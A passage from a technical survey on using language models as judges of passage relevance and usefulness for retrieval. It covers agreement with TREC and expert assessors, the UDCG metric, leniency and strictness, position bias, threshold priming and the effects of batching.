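A judge can also label the examples used to train a search engine, before any search is run. In *Leveraging LLMs for Utility-Focused Annotation*, Zhang and colleagues had models label training data for nearly 500,000 Bing queries. Each model picked relevant passages, drafted an answer from them, and then selected or ranked the passages by their usefulness for that answer.

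Each stage brought Qwen2.5-32B's choices closer to the single passage that people had typically marked for each query, but lost some of those passages.

| Stage | Passages kept per query | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance selection | 6.2 | 15.1% | 92.8% |
| Usefulness selection | 2.9 | 29.5% | 84.8% |
| Top tenth of the usefulness ranking | 1.0 | 71.3% | 72.0% |

The precision figures are probably too low, because a passage that nobody marked may still answer the query.

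The researchers then trained search engines on the different labels. On new Bing queries, engines trained on model labels scored 35.3 to 35.7 out of 100 for how high they ranked the marked passage, while one trained on human labels scored 38.6. This test favours the human labels because the same kind of labels determine the score. On other collections, engines trained on the models' usefulness labels did better than the one trained on human labels.

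Training on model labels first and then on all the human labels worked best. Using only 20% of the human labels in the second step roughly matched training on all the human labels alone. A team with a new archive and little money for labelling therefore has good reason to start with model labels and spend its budget on a smaller set of human labels.

Search engines trained on usefulness labels also performed better than those trained on labels based on each passage's measured effect on answers. Measuring that effect requires a known answer for every training question, and search engines trained on these measurements tend to generalize poorly to other tasks.

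### Passages that make answers worse

A model may base its answer on a useless passage that a person could usually skip. In the 2026 experiments by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B gave wrong answers to about 14% of the Natural Questions that it could answer unaided once it had read the 20 retrieved passages. On 2WikiQA, whose questions often require combining facts from several articles, the figure was 29%.

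Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, score this harm along with the benefit. They show a model the question and one passage, and tell it to decline if the passage doesn't contain enough information. They then read off the probability that it declines:

- If the passage contains the answer, its utility is 1 − P(decline).
- If it doesn't, its utility is −(1 − P(decline)).

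Suppose the question is about a firm's emissions this year. Given a passage about the cafeteria, the model declines to answer 98% of the time, so the passage's utility is −0.02. Given a passage with last year's emissions, it declines only 10% of the time, so that passage's utility is −0.90. A grader who marks passages as relevant or irrelevant might give both passages the same label.

The researchers gave six models one passage that contained the answer and four that didn't. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower when the four were strongly distracting than when they were weakly distracting. For Llama 3.3-70B, the largest model tested, it was 83.5% instead of 90.3%.

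Another test compared two ways of choosing the best five of 25 passages for each question. Both put relevant passages first, but one filled any remaining places in search order and the other filled them with the least distracting passages. For the 70B model, the second method raised correct answers only from 78.4% to 80.2%, but cut wrong answers from 9.5% to 3.0%. Most of the avoided errors became refusals to answer. That is a large gain when an analyst would act on a wrong figure but would look further after a refusal. The test assumed perfect relevance labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had supplied most of them, and it could see the correct answers when it did so.

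Their measure of a whole set of passages, UDCG, combines benefit and harm:

score = average helpfulness − ⅓ × average distraction.

A final step maps the score to a value between 0 and 1 without changing the order. Suppose a set of five has one passage with a helpfulness of 0.9 and four with a distraction of 0.1 each. Before the final step, the set's score is 0.18 − 0.08/3 = 0.15. If the four each have a distraction of 0.9, the score is 0.18 − 0.72/3 = −0.06. Precision is 20% in both cases.

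To test UDCG, the researchers drew ten random sets of five passages per question and checked whether higher-scoring sets led to better answers. They ranked correct answers above refusals and refusals above wrong answers. The paper reports that UDCG improves the correlation between passage scores and answer quality by up to 36%. Averaged over 30 combinations of model and dataset, the correlation is 0.64 for UDCG, 18% higher than the 0.54 for nDCG, the standard measure that gives more credit to passages near the top. Plain precision, which ignores order, reaches 0.58.

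The penalty for distraction accounts for a little under half of UDCG's lead over precision on Natural Questions. The rest comes from grading how easily the model can use each relevant passage. UDCG requires token probabilities, and someone must first decide which passages contain the answer.

The best threshold is higher when a model reads the kept passages than when a careful human does, because R in the cost rule then includes the chance that a useless passage distracts the model and spoils its answer. A team that serves both could use a low threshold for people and a higher one for the model.

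### A test with long answers

Most of these experiments used questions with a one-line answer, but *Assessing the Downstream Utility of Evidence-Aware Retrieval in RAG* (Ghosh, Mukhopadhyay and Chatterjee, 2026) used 18 topics from the 2025 TREC RAG evaluation that call for long answers. GPT-4.1 graded passages from 0 to 3 for how well they supported an answer. A filter removed passages graded below 2 and replaced them with lower-ranked passages that scored 2 or higher. For comparison, the researchers removed the same number of similar passages at random. Gemma 3 27B wrote answers from both sets.

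Two people checked a sample of the passages on which the methods differed. Both found evidence supporting the answer in 14 of 15 passages that only the filter kept. Of 15 that only the random method kept, one person found such evidence in 11 and the other in 12. The filter therefore improved the evidence, but most of the passages it rejected in this sample were useful. In a separate sample of 14 passages that GPT-4.1 and two smaller models had all rejected, the two people found supporting evidence in 10 and 11. These samples are small, but they suggest that a threshold of 2 is too strict where a missed passage could decide the outcome.

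Whether the answers improved depended on which model graded them. When Qwen3-30B graded them, the filter raised the share of vital facts that the answers fully covered by 2.9 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 5, a newer model, graded the same answers, and its grades showed no change. The two sets of grades agreed on the direction of the effect for only 8 of the 18 topics.

The effect on answers also depended on the writing model's instructions. Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4.1's grades to choose between search systems. With a standard prompt, this didn't improve the answers. When the prompt told Gemma to cover more distinct facts, it raised the answers' score by 5.8 points with Qwen as the grader and 3.2 with Claude. A filter can find more evidence without improving the answer if the writing model leaves that evidence out.

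Search scores also did not predict which answers would be good on a new topic, even when they counted only passages that supported the answer. UDCG did better, but on short questions and by using how each passage affected the answering model's output, so there is little reason to expect similar results on long reports.

### Passages that matter even when the answer stays the same

Measuring utility requires a way to tell whether an answer is right, and a question such as "Should we settle this lawsuit?" has no answer key. A team can test a judge on trivia or other questions with known answers, but it can't directly measure utility for the decision it is trying to make.

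A better answer also doesn't prove that the passage's content helped. *Evaluating Compressed Memory* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested xRAG, a system that compresses each passage into a single vector before the model reads it. On TriviaQA, answers scored 19.4 out of 100 for overlap with the accepted answers when the model had no passage, and 29.9 when it had the retrieved one. A passage retrieved for a different question raised the score to 24.8, about half of the gain. Ordinary text may behave differently, but comparing against an unrelated passage takes little extra work.

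Testing passages one at a time, like judging them one at a time, misses evidence that is useful only in combination. For example, emissions per employee and headcount give total emissions only when used together. Individual tests also miss repetition and conflict between relevant passages. *Less is More for RAG* (2026) points out that both can lower the passages' value as a set.

For legal and financial work, the biggest problem is that a passage scores zero when the model already knows the answer. A lawyer can't cite a model's memory in court, and an analyst needs the page that states the emissions figure even if the model gave the figure correctly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their measure leaves out a passage's value for attribution and trust. The omission grows as models improve, because the more questions a model can answer from memory, the fewer passages count as useful. A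 judge prompt for document review should therefore drop the instruction to prefer information that is new to the model, and ask whether the passage would support the answer for someone who has to check it.

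## Large comparisons with human relevance labels

UsefulBench used three analysts and 15 company reports. Studies of relevance are much larger, since professional assessors grade thousands of passages and some studies compare dozens of judges on the same labels. A relevance judge works like a usefulness judge, but its task is easier. GPT-4.1, for example, matched the UsefulBench analysts more closely on relevance than on usefulness. A judge that often misses relevant passages will probably miss useful ones too, but doing well on relevance doesn't guarantee doing well on usefulness.

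### Grading passages and ranking search systems

Most of these studies come from researchers who compare search systems. They label passages, score each system by the relevant passages it returns, and rank the systems. The judge's labels therefore only need to be accurate enough to put the systems in the right order.

Suppose three systems each return 100 passages, and a judge recognises 60% of the relevant ones but also accepts 20% of the others.

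| Search system | Relevant, according to people | Relevant passages the judge accepts | Other passages the judge accepts | Judge's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 48 | 4 | 52 |
| B | 50 | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| C | 20 | 12 | 16 | 28 |

People and the judge both rank A first, B second and C third. Kendall's tau, the usual measure of agreement between rankings, is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Here it is 1, the maximum. Yet the judge missed 60 of the 150 relevant passages, and its kappa is only 0.40. The rankings still match because the judge makes errors at the same rates for all three systems. When the judge is used as a filter, its errors don't cancel out, and the reader never sees the 60 missed passages.

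### The claim that judges could replace assessors

NIST runs a yearly evaluation of search systems called TREC, the Text REtrieval Conference. After its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, the developers of UMBRELA concluded that model labels could replace human labels for ranking systems and that having people help the model added little.

Ian Soboroff of NIST took the opposite view in his 2024 paper *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) cites that paper on the danger of circularity, which arises when one model both ranks and labels the passages, because its labels will favour its own ranking. The labels also limit what an evaluation can measure, since a search system that recognises relevant passages better than the judge loses marks wherever the two disagree.

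Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz showed that this weakness can be exploited. According to Rahmani and colleagues, Clarke and Dietz built a search run with the same method that the 2024 track used to collect and label passages automatically, and the run scored higher with the automatic labels than with the human ones.

Supporters of automatic labels point to the high rank correlations. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026), who include UMBRELA's developers, again conclude in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* that such labels are a reliable substitute for comparing whole systems.

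### Results from TREC 2025

The 2025 track used 105 long questions, each covering several sub-questions. One asks how sport affects society, including athletes' pay, inclusion and business. NIST's assessors graded passages for 22 of these questions on a five-point scale. A passage got a 2 for covering one sub-question, a 3 for two or three, and a 4 for four or more. Because the scale measures breadth, a passage that fully answers just one sub-question gets a 2, and a threshold of 3 would discard it.

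The organisers also had a group of models grade passages, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. They scored 46 search runs with each set of labels. Only 41 of the 1,035 pairs of runs were in opposite orders under the two sets on their measure of ranking quality for the first 30 passages, which gives a tau of about 0.92.

Much of this agreement comes from distinguishing good systems from bad ones. Among the ten runs that scored highest with the human labels, 11 of the 45 pairs switch order, and tau falls to 0.51. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) cites an earlier experiment that also found a tau of about 0.51 among the 20 best systems. A team choosing between two strong search systems therefore still needs human labels.

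Agreement on single passages was poor. Five groups submitted 36 sets of grades, and the highest kappa with NIST's labels was 0.21, for gpt-oss-120b at medium reasoning effort. GPT-4.1 reached 0.19, the combined models 0.18, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.15 and GPT-5 0.10. More reasoning did not reliably help, since gpt-oss-120b scored only 0.12 at high effort. The strongest models of December 2026 are newer than all of these and may do better.

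The organisers also list an "agreement" share of at most 34%, but its meaning is unclear. Arampatzis, Perifanis and Arampatzis (*Justification Retrieval with LLMs, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Labels*) entered judges built on very small models, and these judges had kappas of 0.05 or less. For one of their runs, the official shares for agreement, disagreement and ties add up to 110%.

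The prompt may explain some of the low kappas. It told the models to lower a grade by one if the passage contained some unrelated information and by two if it contained a lot, but the assessors' scale had no such deduction. In document analysis, this instruction could be harmful because it would lower the grade of a page of boilerplate that contains the one figure an analyst needs.

### How agreement depends on the cut

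Rahmani and colleagues collected 42 sets of model grades from a 2024 competition called LLMJudge. Every set covers the same 4,423 question–passage pairs, which NIST's assessors had graded from 0 to 3. The models include GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, all now old. Agreement with the assessors on the four grades was low, with a kappa of at most 0.29, but the model grades ranked search systems in a similar order to the assessors' grades, with a tau of at least 0.82.

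The table shows four of these judges. The recall and precision figures follow from the published kappas and grade counts, with a threshold of 2 for the judges' grades and the assessors' grades of 2 and 3 counted as relevant.

| Judge | Kappa, four grades | Tau | Share graded 2 or 3 | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, scoring four criteria separately | 0.18 | 0.95 | 60% | 87% | 39% |
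| Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned on older TREC labels | 0.18 | 0.95 | 15% | 30% | 53% |
| GPT-4o with UMBRELA | 0.29 | 0.90 | 19% | 46% | 64% |
| FLAN-T5-large, checking ten questions per query | 0.08 | 0.83 | 2% | 4% | 48% |

The two Llama judges have the same kappa and tau, but one would keep 87% of the relevant passages and the other 30%. A team could not tell from either coefficient that the second judge was unsafe at this threshold. GPT-4o had the highest kappa of all 42 judges and would still lose more than half of the relevant passages.

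Kappa also changes with the point at which grades count as relevant. The next table shows it for three possible cuts.

| Judge | 1 and above | 2 and above | 3 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with UMBRELA | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, simple prompt | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B with the Bing prompt | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

The Llama judge in this table never gave a score of 3, so a threshold of 3 would discard every passage. GPT-3.5 did worst at the lowest threshold, which a high-stakes filter is most likely to use. A team should therefore measure a judge's recall and precision, as well as kappa, at the threshold it plans to use.

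### Why coefficients disagree on the same labels

Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared several measures of agreement at Bloomberg, using 117 queries from users of its legal research products. People and models graded the relevance of retrieved passages from 1 to 4. The table shows three of the six models they tested.

| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama 2 70B | Prometheus 2 8x7B |
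|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 56% | 26% | 40% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.35 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.32 | 0.43 |
| Gwet's AC2, linear weights | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
| Gwet's AC2, quadratic weights | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |

GPT-4o's agreement with people looks weak by kappa (0.35) and strong by AC2 with quadratic weights (0.78), although both describe the same grades.

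One cause is that plain kappa counts near misses as full disagreements, while quadratic weights give 89% credit for an error of one grade on this scale and 56% for an error of two. Linear weights give 67% and 33%, and switching to them is enough to lower GPT-4o's AC2 from 0.78 to 0.63.

Near misses can matter a great deal in a filter. If the threshold is 3 and the judge gives a 2 to a passage the lawyers graded 3, the filter discards the passage and the reader never sees it, even though the judge's score earns 89% credit.

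Another cause is the correction for chance. When most labels fall in one category, kappa and alpha include a high estimate of chance agreement, so both can be low even when raters usually agree. Pradhan and colleagues therefore recommend AC2 for skewed labels. But skew probably explains less of GPT-4o's gap than near misses do. Alpha is also sensitive to skew, yet GPT-4o's alpha is 0.70, probably because alpha counts near misses as partial agreement.

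AC2 has a serious weakness when useful passages are rare. With only two categories, it estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the shares that the person and the judge label useful. Take the earlier collection of 1,000 passages with 20 useful ones. A program that discards everything agrees with 98% of the labels, and q is (2% + 0%) / 2 = 1%. Chance agreement is then 0.0198, so

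AC2 = (0.98 − 0.0198) / (1 − 0.0198) = 0.98.

The program finds no useful passages, yet its AC2 is nearly perfect and its kappa is 0. A high AC2 therefore doesn't show that a filter can find rare evidence.

Rank correlation has a different weakness, because it ignores any shift that affects all grades equally. A judge that graded every passage one step too high would never match a person's grade, but would still have a perfect rank correlation. This may be why Llama 2 matched people's exact grades only 26% of the time but had a Spearman correlation of 0.68. Prometheus beat Llama 2 on kappa and alpha but lost to it on rank correlation, so which judge a team chooses can depend on the measure it uses. Rank correlation is more useful if the team will set its own threshold from labelled examples, and exact agreement is more useful if it will use the grades as they are.

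### Legal documents with four expert assessors

*NormasTCU* (2026) tests newer models on rules and orders issued by Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Half of the collection's 14,469 documents have fewer than about 925 characters, which makes many of them the length of a typical passage or shorter. Four of the court's auditors graded 812 query-document pairs as irrelevant (0), partially relevant (1) or relevant (2).

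The auditors all agreed on 54% of the pairs. On 18%, one auditor gave a 0 and another a 2, often because they read a short query differently. For the query "rules of procedure", one auditor might count every amendment as relevant and another only the rules themselves. Kappa with quadratic weights was 0.55 to 0.73 between auditors, and 0.32 to 0.53 between an auditor and a model. The models agreed with the auditors less than the auditors agreed with one another, even on this measure, which penalizes small disagreements less than large ones.

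The models usually graded too high. The auditors' average grade was 1 or above for 37% of the pairs. With a simple prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 graded 48% of the pairs that high, and GPT-5 mini 74%. On the pairs where the auditors were unanimous, GPT-5 mini gave a 2 to 85% of the relevant documents but a 0 to only 51% of the irrelevant ones. DeepSeek gave a 2 to 71% of the relevant documents and a 0 to 77% of the irrelevant ones.

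DeepSeek was closest to the auditors on single documents, but with the simple prompt, GPT-5 mini's grades were better for ranking 15 search systems by nDCG (a tau of 0.92 against 0.81). When the systems were ranked by precision or recall over the first ten results, no model reached a tau of 0.9, the level at which researchers often treat rankings as equivalent. Eight of the 15 systems were variants of BM25, so this is a narrow test.

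The models' grades sometimes reproduced the reference ranking better than a single auditor's did. One auditor's labels gave a tau of only 0.16 for recall, but that auditor had left 99 pairs ungraded, and recall is very sensitive to missing labels. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that a model judges relevance better than one expert.

### Whether judges are too lenient or too strict

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, also found that language models grade leniently. They gave a version of the UMBRELA prompt to four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and compared the grades with NIST's labels from 2019 and 2020. The models graded 45% to 67% of passages too high and 5% to 12% too low. When they answered a yes-or-no question instead, they rated 19% to 45% too high and 2% to 11% too low. When the models overrated irrelevant passages, they usually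 gave grades in the middle of the scale and rarely gave the top grade.

Some of this imbalance comes from the labels. A judge can't grade a passage too low if the assessors gave it a 0, or too high if they gave it a 3, and low grades are much more common. In the LLMJudge collection, assessors gave a 0 to 45% of pairs and a 3 to 9%. So even a judge that made random errors would seem lenient.

The models' confidence did not help identify inflated grades. On the 2019 data, Gemma 3 4B's average token probability was 0.987 when it correctly accepted a passage and 0.989 when it wrongly accepted one, so a threshold on that probability would do little to remove the errors.

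Large models can be lenient too. At TREC 2025, gpt-oss-120b and NIST's assessors both checked whether cited passages supported the sentences in generated answers. The model gave every run that both checked a higher average score than the assessors did.

Saha and colleagues found the opposite error in some models. The models classified Wikipedia articles as relevant or irrelevant. The articles came from INEX, an older evaluation whose assessors had highlighted all the relevant text in each one. The table gives results for the 2009 queries, and the irrelevant articles are ones that search systems had ranked in the top 100.

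| Model | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 22% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 19% |

Llama was far too lenient, while the two GPT models missed around two-fifths of the relevant articles. Saha and colleagues conclude that more capable models are stricter, but they treat GPT-4o mini as the most advanced of the three, although it is older than GPT-4.1 mini. Three models are also too few to establish a trend.

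The type of document may explain much of the strictness. An INEX article counts as relevant if any part of it is, but a model that judges the article as a whole could reasonably label a long article with one relevant paragraph as not relevant. TREC passages are much shorter, which leaves less room for this disagreement. However, GPT-4o with UMBRELA was also strict on the short passages in LLMJudge, giving a 2 or 3 to 19% of them, while the assessors gave those grades to 27%. Since some judges are strict, no single correction for leniency will suit them all.

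At a fixed threshold, a strict judge leaves less to read than a lenient one but misses more relevant articles. Suppose 20 of 1,000 articles are relevant and the rates in the table hold. Llama would keep about 18 relevant articles and 685 irrelevant ones, and GPT-4.1 mini would keep about 12 and 220. GPT-4.1 mini has much higher precision, but if missing a relevant article is more than about 80 times as bad as reading an irrelevant one, Llama's errors do less harm overall.

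Leniency is often easier to correct than strictness. If a judge grades everything one step too high, raising the threshold by one step removes the excess. If a judge is too strict, lowering the threshold can recover the relevant passages it rejected only if they score above the useless ones.

### Whether judges point to the right text

A model can judge a document relevant for the wrong reason. To test for this, Saha and colleagues gave models articles known to be relevant and asked them to copy out all the relevant text. They gave each model six worked examples and compared its selections with the assessors' highlights.

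With one set of examples, GPT-4.1 mini found 72% of the highlighted text on the 2009 queries, and 62% of the text it selected was highlighted. With examples that had longer articles, it found 81% of the highlighted text, and 58% of the text it selected was highlighted. Llama found 71% with the longer examples, but mostly because it selected so much text. It copied more than half of the article in 81% of cases.

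Both models had more trouble when the relevant text was a small part of a long article or was scattered across it. In the longer examples, 62% of the text GPT-4.1 mini selected was highlighted when the relevant part was one continuous block, and 50% when it was in several places. This is a good reason to split long documents before judging them.

The test doesn't show how often a model's "yes" was right for the wrong reason, because selecting text was a separate task from judging relevance. But the method would suit a high-stakes filter, because if the judge has to quote the text that makes a passage useful, a reviewer can quickly see from the quotation whether the judge relied on the emissions figure or on a general statement about climate policy.

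### How an overall score can hide weak discrimination

Many of these studies pool the labels from all their questions, which can make a judge look better than it is. Suppose 8 of 10 passages are relevant to one question and 2 of 10 to another, and a judge scores every passage 80 for the first question and 20 for the second. Its scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the labels and an AUROC of 0.80, even though it cannot distinguish between passages for the same question. A threshold of 50 would keep every passage for the first question and discard every passage for the second, including the two relevant ones.

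*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* reports this problem for GPT-5, in a test on chatbot responses instead of passages. The model scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores across all responses, but 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Choosing the highest-scored response to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement that perfect selection would have achieved over random choice.

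Ties were part of the cause. GPT-5 used only about 20 of the 101 available scores and gave equal scores to 67% of pairs of responses to the same prompt. On 7,000 pairs, the model gained 61% of the possible improvement when it compared the two responses directly and 21% when it scored them separately.

Passages may be easier to separate than chatbot responses, since a search usually returns some that are clearly off-topic. But a filter must still distinguish between passages retrieved for the same question. The correlation of 0.73 in the Bloomberg study could partly reflect differences between queries, if some had mostly good results and others mostly bad ones. A team testing a judge should therefore calculate recall and ranking quality for each question, and look at the worst questions as well as the average.

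## Experiments that change order, wording or missing context

Comparing a judge's grades with human labels shows how often the judge errs but seldom why. To find causes, researchers keep the question and the passage the same, change one thing that shouldn't matter, such as the order of passages in the prompt, and count how many judgments change. They can do this without human labels, because a judge that gives the same passage two different grades must be wrong at least once. They also need a baseline for the count, because some judgments change even after a trivial edit, such as renaming the passages' identifiers.

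A small shift in grades matters most near the threshold. Suppose a judge reads 20 useful passages one at a time and grades 16 of them 2 or 3. With a threshold of 2, recall is 80%. An engineer then batches the passages to save money, and the new order lowers four of the useful ones from 2 to 1. The average grade of the useful passages falls by only 0.2, but recall falls to 60%. One of those four passages could be a footnote that corrects a firm's emissions figure.

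### Position bias in pairs and lists

A judge that compares two passages should choose the same one whichever comes first. Yu and colleagues tested this with their four small open models. They paired web-search passages that NIST's assessors had graded differently, had each model choose one, and then swapped the order. Depending on the model and the year of the data, 24% to 45% of choices reversed. Nearly a third reversed even when one passage was among the best for the question and the other was not relevant.

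When a model chose the same passage in both orders, it was right 85% to 93% of the time, so swapping the order is a good way to find reliable choices. Token probabilities don't identify them well, because in about three-quarters of the pairs where the model changed its choice after the swap, it gave its choice a probability above 0.95 in both orders.

Larger models vary widely in position bias. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) showed pairs of chatbot answers to 21 judges in both orders. An unbiased judge would pick the first-placed answer half the time. The table shows how far some judges were from that.

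| Judge | Distance from 50%, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 4.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.2 |

A newer or larger model is not always less biased. GPT-5.4 did worse than both the older GPT-4o and its own smaller version. None of these judges is among the strongest models of December 2026.

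Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal a model's bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 8B had the largest biases of the 21 models, yet they almost always gave the same verdict when Norman and colleagues reran a comparison.

The measure in the table can also miss some order effects. If half of a judge's reversals favour the first position and half favour the second, the measured bias is zero. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) studied lists of recommended items and concluded that removing the average advantage of certain positions doesn't make a model's preferences consistent. Counting reversals as well would reveal the effects that cancel out in the average.

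Bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4.1 points from 50% in the test on chatbot answers, but *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that order affected 908 of Haiku's comparisons in a test on summaries. Haiku chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those, and whichever came first in only one. Order affected only 142 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's comparisons.

In *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking*, Huang, Madala and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the variation in a judge's decisions about a list of passages comes from the order of the list. They gave a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model one relevant passage with one or nine others and asked it to select the relevant ones, 30 times per question. In some runs they kept the prompt identical, in others they shuffled the passages, and in others they also replaced the passages that accompanied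 the relevant one.

The order of the passages explained about 16% of the variation with two passages in the prompt and 36% with ten. The choice of the other passages explained about 9% in both cases, and the rest was randomness in the model's output. The questions were hard, and the model recognised the relevant passage only 26% to 28% of the time, so an easier collection might give different shares.

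### Threshold priming

A judge's grade for a passage can depend on where the passage appears (position bias) and on the quality of the passages before it (threshold priming). In threshold priming, the earlier passages can change the standard the judge applies. People also show this effect, tending to grade a document higher after seeing several poor ones.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, tested whether earlier passages in a batch change the grades that language models give to later ones. They used ten web-search questions and ran 20 trials for each. In each trial, they drew four or eight passages that NIST's assessors had graded 2, and placed them once after passages graded 3 and once after passages graded 0. The model graded each whole batch in one prompt, on a scale adapted from UMBRELA.

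The table shows the average grade that each model gave, across the ten questions, to the passages whose correct grade was 2.

| Model | After four 3s | After four 0s | After eight 3s | After eight 0s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4 | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| Llama 2 13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

For the two OpenAI models, the opening passages shifted later grades by about half a grade or more. On a question about the life cycle of fleas, GPT-4 (which the paper also calls GPT-4o) gave the same passages an average grade of 1.01 after eight excellent passages and 2.11 after eight irrelevant ones. The effect disappeared for Llama 2 70B in the longer batches, and most models showed little or none of it on a question about mechanical ventilation.

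These results suggest that it is risky to list the passages in a batch by search score, as software often does. This order tends to put the most relevant passages first, which would lead the judge to grade the later ones more harshly. A passage that deserved a 2 could then fall below the threshold because more relevant passages came before it.

A follow-up by Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), *Mitigating the Threshold Priming Effect in Large Language Model-Based Relevance Judgments*, extended the test to 49 questions but again used old models, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3. It tried to reduce priming by telling the model to adopt a particular personality. A persona low in neuroticism reduced priming in six of eight set-ups for every model. One high in openness did so in all eight for Llama 3 70B but only two for GPT-3.5. The paper counts improvements without giving their size. It also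 didn't check whether the grades stayed accurate, which matters because a persona that made the model give every passage the same grade would also eliminate priming.

### A newer test of batches

The most thorough recent experiment, *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), had language models rate the harmfulness of social media comments, mark short student answers and assign star ratings to reviews. It did not test retrieved passages. Each task had 2,000 items, with 25 in each prompt. The researchers then shuffled all the items into new batches and counted the yes-or-no decisions that changed.

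For five open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters, putting items in new batches changed 11% to 22% of decisions about comments and student answers. Renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction changed only 4% to 8%. For four models with 14 to 32 billion parameters, new batches changed 6% to 15%. Star ratings were much easier, and 3% to 4% of those decisions changed. Judging usefulness is probably closer to the harder tasks, since even experts often disagree about it.

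These changes barely affected measured accuracy. For the five smaller models, AUROC against human labels changed by between −0.033 and +0.010, because some items moved up and others down. A team that validated its batches by overall accuracy would have approved a judge whose decisions depended heavily on how the software grouped the items.

Xie and Alanwar explain why small effects on scores become large effects on decisions. In their model, scores follow a normal distribution, and the batch accounts for a share D of the variance. If the threshold is at the median score,

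share of decisions that change = arccos(1 − D) / π.

If D is 1%, 4.5% of decisions change, rising to 14.4% if D is 10%. A filter for rare evidence keeps far fewer than half of the passages, so decisions about the passages it keeps are more likely to change. Under the same assumptions, if D is 1% and the filter keeps the top 2% of passages, a new batch would change only about 0.5% of all decisions, but about 14% of the passages kept the first time would fall below the threshold.

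The order of the other items mattered most, followed in most cases by the item's own position. The choice of other items in the prompt also had an effect. To find out how the other items influenced a grade, the researchers stopped the smaller models just before they graded a target item and edited what came before it. In the two harder tasks, replacing only the grades already written changed 7% to 23% of the target decisions, and replacing only the texts of the other items changed 9% to 26%. A judge that grades in batches is therefore influenced by both its own earlier grades and the other passages.

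### One passage per call, or several orders

Putting only one passage in each prompt prevents both position bias between passages and threshold priming, because the prompt contains no other passages or earlier grades. This costs more, since the model has to process the instructions again for every passage. Many providers reduce the cost by caching the processed instructions and charging less to reuse them.

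Suppose the instructions and question take up 1,000 tokens, each passage takes up 200, and the provider charges a tenth of the normal price for cached text.

| Method | Input cost per passage, in full-price tokens |
|---|---|
| 25 passages per prompt, no cache | 1,000/25 + 200 = 240 |
| One passage per prompt, no cache | 1,000 + 200 = 1,200 |
| One passage per prompt, with cache | 100 + 200 = 300 |

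Caching cuts the extra cost from 400% to 25%. These figures exclude the cost of output and the one-time cost of filling the cache. The shared text must come before the passage. According to Xie and Alanwar, commercial providers cache it only if it meets a minimum length, which ranges from 512 to 4,096 tokens depending on the model.

Separate calls make judgments independent, but not always more accurate. Xie and Alanwar compared the judgment each item received alone with its majority judgment across 15 batches, and the two disagreed on 8% to 18% of items. On those items, the majority matched the human label more often in four of ten model-task combinations. The larger models also ranked harmful comments slightly better in batches, because they gave many comments the same grade when judging them alone.

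Context can legitimately change how useful a passage seems. Huang and colleagues give the example of a question about the role of sea otters in kelp forests. A passage explaining that sea urchins can destroy kelp looks irrelevant until the reader learns from another passage that otters eat urchins. A judge that sees one passage at a time will miss such connections. Judging the low-scoring passages again, with the best evidence in the prompt, could recover some of the useful ones.

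Order may also affect how a model grades a single passage, because the prompt still lists the possible grades in some order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) describes a test for this that rotates the grades so that each appears equally often in every position.

Judging a pair of passages in both orders exposes every reversal. A reader who must not miss evidence could keep both passages whenever the choice changes with the order. Lists are harder to correct because the number of possible orders grows quickly with length, as Wang and colleagues point out in their paper on grade distributions. Ten passages can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways.

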